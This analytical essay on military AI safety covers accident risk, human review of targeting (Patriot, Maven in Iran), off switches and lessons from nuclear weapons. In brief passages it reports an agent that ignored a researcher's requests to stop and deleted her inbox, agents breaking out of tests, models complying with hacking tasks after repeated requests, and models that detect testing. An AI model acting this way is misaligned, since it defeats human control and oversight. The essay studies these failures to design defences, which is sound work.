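The same barriers affect accidents differently, because a lack of skill may delay a technology's benefits for longer than its dangers. A country that can't get a system to work at all will have no accidents with it. But one that has the model and the chips without suitable data or experienced operators can still put the system into service, and is likely to have more accidents than the inventor.

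### How more operators mean more accidents

Suppose, with invented figures, that the inventor of a system has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year. Four other countries then acquire it, and each has a 3 percent chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance that nobody has one is the product of the five chances of a safe year. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

1 − 0.99 × 0.97⁴ ≈ 12.4 percent

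| Operators | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The inventor alone, at 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Five operators, all at 1% | 4.9% | 39% |
| The inventor at 1% and four others at 3% | 12.4% | 73% |
| The inventor at zero and four others at 3% | 11.5% | 70% |

Most of the increase in the third row comes from assuming that the newcomers are less careful. The last row shows that the inventor could then barely reduce the total by acting alone, even if it made its own system perfect or gave it up.

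Only some foreign accidents harm the inventor. A drone crash on a foreign test range does not, but a computer virus or a pathogen may. If one foreign accident in four harmed the inventor, its own yearly risk would be about 3.9 percent, still nearly four times what it faced alone.

Assuming that accidents in different countries are independent is also a simplification. If all five countries run copies of the same open-weight model, a hidden fault could affect them all at once. Accidents would then cluster, with more quiet years and some much worse ones.

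The safety record of nuclear weapons can be used to check the rates in the table. Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, notes that despite many close calls no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident. By 2015 the nuclear states had operated their arsenals for a combined total of nearly 400 years. By the rule of three, that record supports an upper bound of about 0.75 percent on each state's annual chance of an accidental detonation. A rate of 3 percent would almost certainly have produced a detonation by then, so the figures in the table are too high for the worst nuclear accident. They are more plausible for lesser accidents such as the American bomber crashes at Goldsboro and Thule, which came only seven years apart.

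### Whether later adopters are less careful

Danzig expects the armed forces that copy American technology to have safety standards that are "less ambitious and less well funded" than American ones. One reason to agree is that, in the race models, a country that is behind has more to gain from skimping on safety. WannaCry is also some evidence for this. Its builders left in a check for an unregistered web address, and a British researcher largely stopped the outbreak within hours by registering it. Their software also had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's design for an atomic bomb was dangerously unstable.

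Copies of AI models often lose protections that the originals had. Closed models run behind filters and monitoring, and their owners can ban users. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without these safeguards, and can usually train it to stop refusing harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. Kimi K3 helped to develop attacks without refusing.

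However, wealthy and experienced states are not always careful. Russia is a major cyber power, but its NotPetya attack did far more collateral damage than Stuxnet. The Pentagon's 2026 orders to deploy new models within 30 days make it harder to assume that American standards will always be higher. Pioneers also run risks that their followers can avoid. American scientists learned about lithium-7 from the Castle Bravo accident, while later bomb designers could know about it in advance.

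The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a related argument about new nuclear states in a published debate with Scott Sagan, whose study of American near misses favoured Perrow's theory. Waltz thought that a country with a few bombs could look after them more easily than a superpower could look after thousands, and would have strong reason to do so. Sagan replied that the armed forces of new nuclear states would have the same organisational failings as America's, often with less civilian supervision, and that countries which build weapons in secret find it harder to discuss the weapons' safety.

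If later adopters are careless partly because they work in secret, denying them technology could make them more careless. A country under embargo builds with whatever parts it can get and cannot learn from others about failures they have already had. Secrecy can do similar harm at home. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before it warned Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the leak, and WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not yet installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time to do so, but the NSA would have lost an intelligence tool. Open weights have a similar advantage, because outside researchers can examine a model for faults that its developer missed.

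Openness cannot be undone, though, and it helps attackers and incompetent operators as well as researchers. An alternative is to share safety methods while keeping the technology secret. In the example above, if this help cut each of the four newcomers' risk from 3 to 2 percent, the combined risk would fall from 12.4 to 8.7 percent, a larger reduction than the inventor could achieve by perfecting its own system. But safety methods can also make a technology easier to adopt. If the same help led two more countries to start using it, each with a 2 percent risk, the combined risk would return to 12.3 percent.

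## Keeping a human in the loop

Countries that invent or copy military AI usually promise that a person will stay in control of it. In November 2026, for example, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. The safety such a promise adds depends on what that person can do when the machine is wrong.

John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) defines the usual terms. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years.

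- **In the loop:** people make all or most of the decisions, and the machine waits for their approval.
- **On the loop:** the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in to stop it.
- **Out of the loop:** the machine acts without guidance, and nobody can intervene. Hawley calls this autonomy.

These terms describe a procedure without showing whether the person in it makes any difference. A manager who signs 500 expense claims a day without reading them has formally approved them but has no real control over them. Someone has effective control over a machine's proposal only if they would probably have refused a bad one. Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense (2017), writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

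### Why the benefit may be small and shrinking

The CNAS summary of Danzig's report calls humans in the loop a safeguard "of little and declining benefit". His interview with Breaking Defense suggests three reasons.

The human in the loop relies on the machine for facts. Missile crews see enemy missiles only as symbols that software has produced from radar data, so a person who judges the software by its own display can catch only the errors that show up there. If a coding mistake made a program list live ammunition as training rounds, the officer using it would find out only after giving the order to fire.

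A person may have access to better evidence but no time to examine it before the machine's proposal expires or the enemy's missile arrives.

Operators who watch a reliable machine become less attentive, and they lose skill because they get little practice at the task it has taken over. Military operators are also often newly trained 18-year-olds, or officers who change jobs too quickly to become experts.

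The benefit of human review can decline as the machine improves. In a hypothetical case, a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and an alert reviewer catches 60 percent of them. The reviewer prevents 30 errors and misses 20. A better program makes 10 errors, but its reviewer has come to trust it and catches 20 percent. The system is now safer because 8 errors get through instead of 20, but the reviewer prevents only 2. Officials who still count on the reviewer as a strong safeguard will be wrong, because the added safety comes from the program's accuracy.

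### Patriot in 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an older system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit, but Patriot works in much busier skies. According to Hawley, the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its mind after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Scuds arrived too fast for people to manage each step.

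On the night of 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Brookings recounts that the soldiers believed they were firing at an Iraqi anti-radar missile. The computer had misclassified the jet, and the equipment meant to identify it as friendly did not. A British inquiry found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide and that their training had given little attention to false alarms.

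Commanders then added a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would follow. The first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

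The extra check became part of the cause because it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, which the director approved without realising it. An army board later recommended reprimanding him, finding that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and writes that the crews in both cases did what they had been trained to do.

By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 missile engagements in the invasion hit friendly aircraft. All three of Danzig's reasons apply, because the system itself generated the false tracks, the crews had very little time, and they did not fully understand the mode they were using. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But the shootdowns are limited evidence against human approval in general. CNAS describes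 humans as "in the loop" in both incidents, whereas by Hawley's definitions a crew using automatic mode is only on the loop. A crew that has to authorise each shot, with time to call for a second opinion, might have done better.

### Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447 involved a different arrangement, in which people serve as the backup when the automation shuts off. On 1 June 2009 the airliner was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot with the junior co-pilot at the controls. The senior co-pilot had recently woken from a rest, according to Breaking Defense, and the captain had left to take one. Ice then blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected.

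French investigators used the flight recorders to reconstruct what the pilots knew. Within about 20 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, one of them said that they had lost the speeds. The junior co-pilot had already begun to pull the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until its wings lost lift. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, and by then the airspeed readings were mostly working again. None of the three said that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

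Four minutes was long enough to recover by lowering the nose, and for most of that time the instruments showed the necessary information, but the pilots could not make sense of it. They had not been trained to fly that aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, because the autopilot normally did the flying there. The stall warning also confused them. Its designers had programmed it to stop when measured speed fell very low, so at times it stopped in the worst part of the stall and sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. More time would have helped little without better training and a less misleading alarm.

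### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person who was right to doubt a machine. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, which it was. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018) describes his decision as a guess based on gut instinct, and warns that an officer who trusted the system could have caused a nuclear war.

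Petrov had not only instinct to go on but also background knowledge that the satellites could not supply. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust the satellite system, which was new. Soviet ground radars had not confirmed the launch either. Simple arithmetic shows why his doubt was reasonable. If the chance of a real American attack on any given night were 1 in 100,000, and the new system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, false alarms would outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. An alarm would then mean only about a 1 percent chance of attack.

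Unlike the Patriot crews, he had evidence from outside the machine, some minutes to think, and an understanding of how the system might fail. He was an engineer by training, and he later said that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have passed the warning on. If so, the safeguard depended on who was on duty. It is also uncertain how much depended on him, since more senior officers and political leaders would have had to order a retaliation, and they might have doubted the alarm too.

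People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

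### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a survey experiment to measure how often people defer to machines, with roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Famous accidents can't show how often this happens, because nobody records the routine cases.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each judged ten aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

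People changed their answer 23 percent of the time. They were slightly more likely to do so when the round was harder or the adviser had been better tested. The main finding was that the rate varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least changed their answer in about 20 percent of the rounds with AI advice, those with a little more in 25 percent, and those with the most in 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which people know enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits.

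A simpler explanation for some of the deference is that participants could barely do the task. In practice, they were right only 53 percent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50. They had good reason to listen to an adviser, particularly one that had reportedly passed extensive tests, and no way of knowing that the researchers had made much of its advice wrong. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a machine's reputation when they have little skill themselves, much like an untrained crew.

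Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time, against 23 percent for the civilians. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. In the easier rounds, where a careful look would have given the right answer, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and suggest that military education helped.

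But the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They scored 77 percent in practice, against 52 percent for the civilians, so they may have resisted bad advice because they knew the answer rather than because they understood AI. Either explanation supports training, whether in the task or in AI. If skill at the task protected the cadets, an army that lets its software identify all the aircraft will gradually lose that protection. The cadets were volunteers answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and soldiers under attack may behave differently.

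A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, supports the idea of a declining benefit. It reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People seem to stop checking when they rarely find errors. Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models will also encourage operators to defer too much, by giving articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

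### Targeting in Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, was a large test of human review. Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources to support decisions. Claude ran inside Maven, and according to Kane and Chaudhry, the two systems generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

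At 1,000 targets a day, the whole headquarters averages one every 86 seconds. This does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people can review different targets at the same time. The table gives the number of reviews that would have to be in progress at any moment to get through 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

| Time spent on each target | Reviews in progress at once |
|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 1 |
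| 10 minutes | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 21 |
| 2 hours | 83 |

A large headquarters could manage any of these. Some of the review may also have happened earlier. In the usual process, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, staff check targets against "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, a specialist chooses the weapon, and planners write orders, typically two days ahead. The pace also slowed, and after three weeks it had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026).

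Public statements do not reveal how long reviewers took. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said on 11 March that people always make the final decision whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. In written testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, credited the new tools with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Kahn and colleagues describe information reaching senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Both descriptions cover the speed of the process but not the time a person spent deciding. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company that supplies Maven, declined to tell Al-Monitor how the system had performed.

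An earlier case is a reason for caution about dramatic estimates. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, claimed that operators had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, commanders made the most important decision before any operator saw a target.

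Staffing is a better reason for concern than the 86 seconds. Before the war, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift and did nothing but review 1,000 targets in a day, they would have about 14 minutes for each target, or 7 if two people reviewed each one. Central Command surely had more people than that, but such a system is attractive because it needs fewer staff, which also leaves fewer people to check it. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven has since reached 5,000 targets in a day, which would cut the 14 minutes to less than 3.

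Tech Brew reports that in American military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent for human analysts. The system may well have improved by 2026, and a misidentified object does not necessarily become a target. But the gap suggests that analysts who independently checked the original images could have caught many errors they would have missed by looking only at Maven's labels.

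On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American officials told the New York Times an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not show whether software proposed the target or what its reviewers saw. If the school was missing from the no-strike list, for example, a careful reviewer using that list could have approved the strike however long the review took. ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, says it is unclear whether analysts in the campaign had the capacity to assess Maven's recommendations and intervene.

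Another difficulty, described in *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), is that when commanders judge the results of a strike through the same data systems that proposed it, they infer the outcome instead of observing it. Reviewers then do not learn which of their approvals were mistakes, and a false belief about a building can persist after the building is destroyed.

### American rules on autonomy in weapons

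The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In April 2026, Annett and Giordano still treated the directive as current and wrote that it mandates human involvement in all operational engagements. This is too strong if it means that a person must approve each shot, because the directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise "appropriate" judgment by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

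The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt. The directive also does not cover software that advises people on where to aim weapons. A system like Maven can shape thousands of strikes without this review because a person formally selects each target.

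The Pentagon could relax the directive without Congress, because it is a departmental policy, not a law. Its wording is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions and warns that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Project Agincourt, the effort to create Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, is due to establish a path to the command by October 2027, and the US Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles.

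Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Only the Senate version included the provision. Such a command might test weapons more thoroughly, but creating it would not settle how much a person must know before approving a strike.

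ARI has proposed that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Suppliers would also have to document their systems' training data and known failures before they could win a contract. Five seconds would prevent the most obvious rubber-stamping, but participants in the aircraft experiments had longer for a much simpler judgement, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The documentation could do more good, because operators would learn from it which recommendations to doubt.

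### When approval adds safety

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, as the Patriot and Vincennes crews did, so approval has a cost as well as a benefit. Let e be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and r the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Let H be the harm from acting on a wrong recommendation, and K the harm from rejecting a correct one. Approval makes the system safer if

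e·c·H > (1 − e)·r·K

Suppose the machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, and the reviewer catches 20 percent of its errors and wrongly rejects 2 percent of its correct recommendations. The left side is then 0.002H and the right side is 0.0198K, so requiring approval helps only if a wrong action does more than about ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

Nuclear launch easily meets that condition, since a mistaken launch would be a catastrophe and a delay is usually survivable if some weapons can ride out an attack. Even an inattentive reviewer is therefore worth having. Strikes planned days ahead will often meet it too, because a depot that is wrongly spared may still be there the next day, whereas an attack on a school can't be undone. Defence against incoming missiles may not meet it. A crew that wrongly refuses to fire can lose its ship, so K may be as large as H, and a slow or doubtful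 reviewer can make things worse. It is then better to limit in advance where and when the automatic mode can operate.

Where approval is worthwhile, its value depends mostly on c. The cases above suggest that reviewers catch more errors when they have evidence from outside the machine, as Petrov did, and when they regularly practise the task. They also need enough colleagues to keep up with the machine's output, and commanders who will not punish them for a refusal that turns out to be wrong. Danzig is right that military AI tends to erode these conditions, but commanders can restore some of them by hiring more analysts or accepting fewer targets a day.

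An armed force can also measure c. Airport security agencies insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and record how many they miss. A headquarters could similarly add deliberately wrong targets to its review queue, with a safeguard to stop anyone from striking them. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject can't replace this test, because a rate near zero could mean either that the machine is rarely wrong or that reviewers aren't checking its recommendations.

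## Planning and designing for failure

Even careful reviewers let some errors through, so a military also needs ways to limit the harm those errors do. Danzig proposes that the United States presume it will suffer accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, and plan for them as seriously as it plans for attack. He also proposes designing systems to contain a failure and recover from it. The United States could do both without anyone else's agreement. The design work has to come early. In his summary for CNAS, Danzig cites insecure computer networks as proof that regaining control of a technology is extremely costly, and perhaps impossible, once a country depends on it.

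### Plans, exercises and inquiries

The American armed forces already plan in detail for accidents with nuclear weapons. They have code words for reporting them, such as "Broken Arrow", a manual for responding to them, and exercises with civilian emergency services. A similar plan for an AI system would settle who may switch it off without asking permission, how its users will work while it is off, and who will preserve the records that investigators need. It would also list every other unit that runs the same model, since their copies would have the same fault.

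Officials find the gaps in such a plan by rehearsing it. In one exercise, they might receive reports that a rival's AI has damaged an American network, with no sign of whether anyone ordered it. In another, they might switch off a headquarters' targeting software for a day to see how many targets the staff can still check by hand. Similarly, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, after nearly a decade without it, partly because an enemy could jam satellite signals. Hegseth's AI strategy discourages this kind of practice, because exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources.

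Danzig also told Breaking Defense that the military should make extensive use of red teams, groups that look for weaknesses as an enemy or a sceptic would. Armed forces need them more than most organisations do because no test range can reproduce what an enemy will think of, whereas a maker of self-driving cars can test on the same roads its customers will use. A red team drawn from the designers' office is less useful because it is likely to share their assumptions, as everyone at Castle Bravo shared the mistaken assumption about lithium-7.

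The US Air Force holds two inquiries into a serious crash. One is a safety investigation, in which witnesses can be promised that commanders will not use their statements to punish them. The other collects its own evidence and publishes its findings. This arrangement partly addresses Scott Sagan's worry that officers hide errors for fear of blame. There is no permanent equivalent for AI accidents, and METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Egan, Michaels and Withers recommend a permanent mechanism for reviewing AI incidents and learning from them in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report of November 2025.

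### Off switches and fallback modes

Danzig gave Breaking Defense two examples of built-in off switches. One was Stuxnet's expiry date of 24 June 2012. The other was Safe Genes, a DARPA programme that sought ways to switch off artificial changes to DNA, for example by inserting genes that suppress the altered ones when a particular enzyme is present.

Each way of triggering an off switch has a weakness in war. An expiry date needs no radio link, but it can't stop a weapon that goes wrong on its first day. A remote command can stop it, unless the enemy is jamming the link. Designers can instead make the weapon stop unless its owner keeps renewing permission, but then the enemy can disarm it by jamming. Renewed permission is probably the better choice near a city, where a runaway weapon does more harm than a lost one.

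Stopping a system can also be dangerous. American nuclear reactors have a SCRAM button, which halts the fission reaction at once. Summer of Protocols' *Killswitch Protocols* (2024) cites it as a case where designers could not separate the system from the means of stopping it. But the fuel keeps giving off heat after fission ends. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors shut down as intended when the earthquake struck, then melted down after the tsunami knocked out their cooling. An air-defence system that shuts down during a raid could similarly leave its ship exposed. Such a system needs a fallback mode, such as manual control, and a crew that has practised using it, unlike the pilots of Air France 447, who had not practised using theirs.

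Engineers also have to distinguish between telling an AI agent to stop and forcing it to stop. The agent that deleted a Meta researcher's inbox ignored her requests to stop. Revoking an agent's passwords or cutting its power works whether or not the agent cooperates, provided it has not copied itself elsewhere.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a test of whether AI agents understand military instructions. Military operators write typical instructions, including orders to abort, and record exactly what they mean by each. The agent then receives them in normal conditions and in conditions manipulated to mislead it. Testers score how closely its interpretation matches the intended meaning, from 0 to 1, and reject any agent whose overall score falls below a threshold. If that score is an average, an agent that understands 99 instructions perfectly but completely misreads the abort order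 would score 0.99, so abort orders need a separate threshold.

Operators don't need an off switch for actions that an AI system has no means to take. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) describes a way to decide which permissions to remove. Testers give the AI realistic tasks, collect its wrong answers and work out which permissions it would need to act on them. They then remove any of those permissions that it would not need to act on the right answers.

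Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an assistant that handles classified records. It has handwritten notes from a top secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. The assistant should leave out the unmarked lines, suggest markings for them and refer them to a human reviewer. One of the three wrong responses the paper lists is to treat the lines as unclassified and include them, which could leak top secret information. Pistillo and colleagues take away the assistant's permissions to write markings into the notes and to summarise unmarked lines, which blocks all three wrong responses without affecting the right one.

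The method is less useful when right and wrong actions need the same permission. A targeting program needs permission to propose buildings as targets, and that permission covers a school as well as an ammunition depot. Pistillo and colleagues also acknowledge that tests may be unrealistic or incomplete, and that a model may detect that it is being tested.

### Six questions before a programme begins

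Some designs are dangerous enough that an agency should think about failure before starting work. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, told The Cipher Brief in *Getting the intelligence edge with high risk high payoff research* that his agency asked programme managers what would happen if its security measures failed, because secrets often leaked. His checklist has six sets of questions.

US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building a system of AI agents for cyber operations, according to *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The system is meant to combine information from several sources in one interface. Suppose a later version could also find flaws in foreign networks and break in by itself.

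1. *How soon could a major rival turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, and how soon could a terrorist group with the resources al-Qaeda had in the early 2000s?* AISI's estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a rival might need less than a year. A terrorist group could wait and download an open version.
2. *Would the agency regret the technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it, and what advantage would last once a competitor followed?* It probably would, since WannaCry's builders used the leaked EternalBlue within a month. The advantage would last only until the targets repaired their flaws.
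3. *How could foreign intelligence misinterpret the programme, and how could the agency reduce that risk?* An agent that maps a power grid to gather intelligence looks much like one preparing to shut the grid down. Keeping it out of nuclear command networks would prevent the most dangerous misreading.
4. *Can the agency develop defences first, or at the same time?* It can, because the same agents could find flaws in American software for engineers to repair.
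5. *Can designers make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce?* They could keep the model on guarded servers and send only small, single-purpose programs into foreign networks. An agent that carried its own weights would leave its victim a complete copy.
6. *What could red teams do to help answer these questions, and whose opinion would the managers particularly respect?* Investigators who have studied agents that broke out of a test would be a good choice.

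These answers favour building the defensive version first and strictly limiting the offensive one. But the checklist does not specify which answers would stop a programme, and managers who want the programme to go ahead help answer the questions. It also deals mainly with leaks, rivals and misreading, and has no direct question about how a technology might fail in its owner's hands, which was half of Danzig's concern. An agency could add a question about how the technology might do serious harm without being attacked, and who could stop it.

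### How engineers made nuclear weapons safer

Danzig's model for designed safety is the protection built around nuclear weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces had custody of some. Nobody can arm a locked weapon without the code, and later locks disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The locks guard against unauthorised use but offer little protection in a fire or crash.

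For accidents, the Pentagon set numerical limits in 1968, the year a B-52 crashed near Thule. The chance that a warhead would detonate by accident could be no more than

- 1 in 1 billion over its lifetime, in normal storage and handling;
- 1 in 1 million for each abnormal event, such as a crash or a fire.

The United States then had almost 30,000 warheads. If each had just met the limit for normal conditions, the chance of any ever detonating under those conditions would have been about 1 in 33,000. The government has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons. If each accident had involved one weapon that just met the limit for abnormal events, the chance of at least one detonation would have been about 1 in 31,000. Most of the accidents involved older weapons that met no such standard.

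No test could demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1 billion, since by the rule of three that would require 3 billion weapon lifetimes without a failure. Engineers at the weapons laboratories instead made safety depend on simple physical facts. "Strong links" are switches that stay open until they receive a long, specific pattern of signals, which a short circuit in burning wreckage is extremely unlikely to reproduce. "Weak links" are parts that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fail in a fire before the strong links do. A badly damaged weapon should therefore be unable to produce a nuclear explosion. At Goldsboro, by contrast, the break-up of the aircraft operated some of the safety devices.

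Replacing the older designs took decades. The first bomb with the new safety features entered service in the late 1970s, and in 1990 the Air Force still had to take a type of nuclear missile off its alert bombers because of what might happen in a fire. This supports Danzig's advice to address safety during design.

Locks and switches also depend on the people who use them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that in the 1970s Strategic Air Command set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the command kept the locks in place but removed the protection they were meant to provide. A headquarters might similarly keep a human reviewer but leave no time for review.

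### What carries over to learning software

Each of these safeguards has a rough counterpart for AI, but none of them works as well.

| Nuclear safeguard | Possible AI counterpart | Main weakness of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | A secret key that the system needs before it will run or fire | Someone who copies the weights can run them on a machine without the lock |
| Strong link | A firing circuit that the model cannot operate by itself | Decision-support software has no firing circuit, and does harm through people who believe it |
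| Weak link | An automatic stop when the system leaves its area or meets unfamiliar conditions | Software that detects unfamiliar conditions can itself be wrong |
| Numerical limit | A maximum rate of wrongful attacks | Nobody can verify a very low rate, and each new model starts again without a record |

The strong link transfers best to autonomous weapons. Designers can put a simple, fixed device between the model and the trigger, such as a switch that disconnects the trigger outside a set area or after a set time. Engineers can analyse this device with traditional methods, and it stays the same when the model is replaced. It won't stop the weapon from choosing a wrong target inside the area, but it limits how many wrong targets the weapon can reach.

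The hardest problem is that model weights can be copied. Matheny told The Cipher Brief that a hydrogen bomb left alone is still one bomb, whereas a pathogen multiplies. Weights do not multiply by themselves, but anyone who has a copy can make more. A thief who steals a locked warhead still has to defeat the lock or rebuild the weapon, while someone who steals weights can make a thousand copies, try a different way of removing the safeguards on each, and keep the one that works.

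Nuclear weapons are also easier to keep locked because they sit idle almost all the time, so locking them interrupts no routine work. A program that sorts intelligence all day is useless while it is locked. Even nuclear planners sometimes put availability first. Until the 1990s, American missile submarines could launch without codes from outside, because a crew that had lost contact could not have received them.

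### Who tests the Pentagon's AI

The armed services and defence agencies that use AI are largely responsible for testing it, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes guidance and offers services such as training. In August 2025 the CDAO, which had reported to the deputy secretary, moved under the official in charge of research and engineering.

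A separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees trials of major weapons. Congress created it in 1983 so that people who were not running a weapons programme would judge the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through testing and monitoring, and for reducing policy barriers. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By then the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the real number was higher. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. A council meant to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

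To see what happens inside individual projects, GAO surveyed ten defence organisations about one use of AI each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any requirements match the department's Responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |
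| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's output after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the office set up an oversight body, or begun to? | 9 yes |

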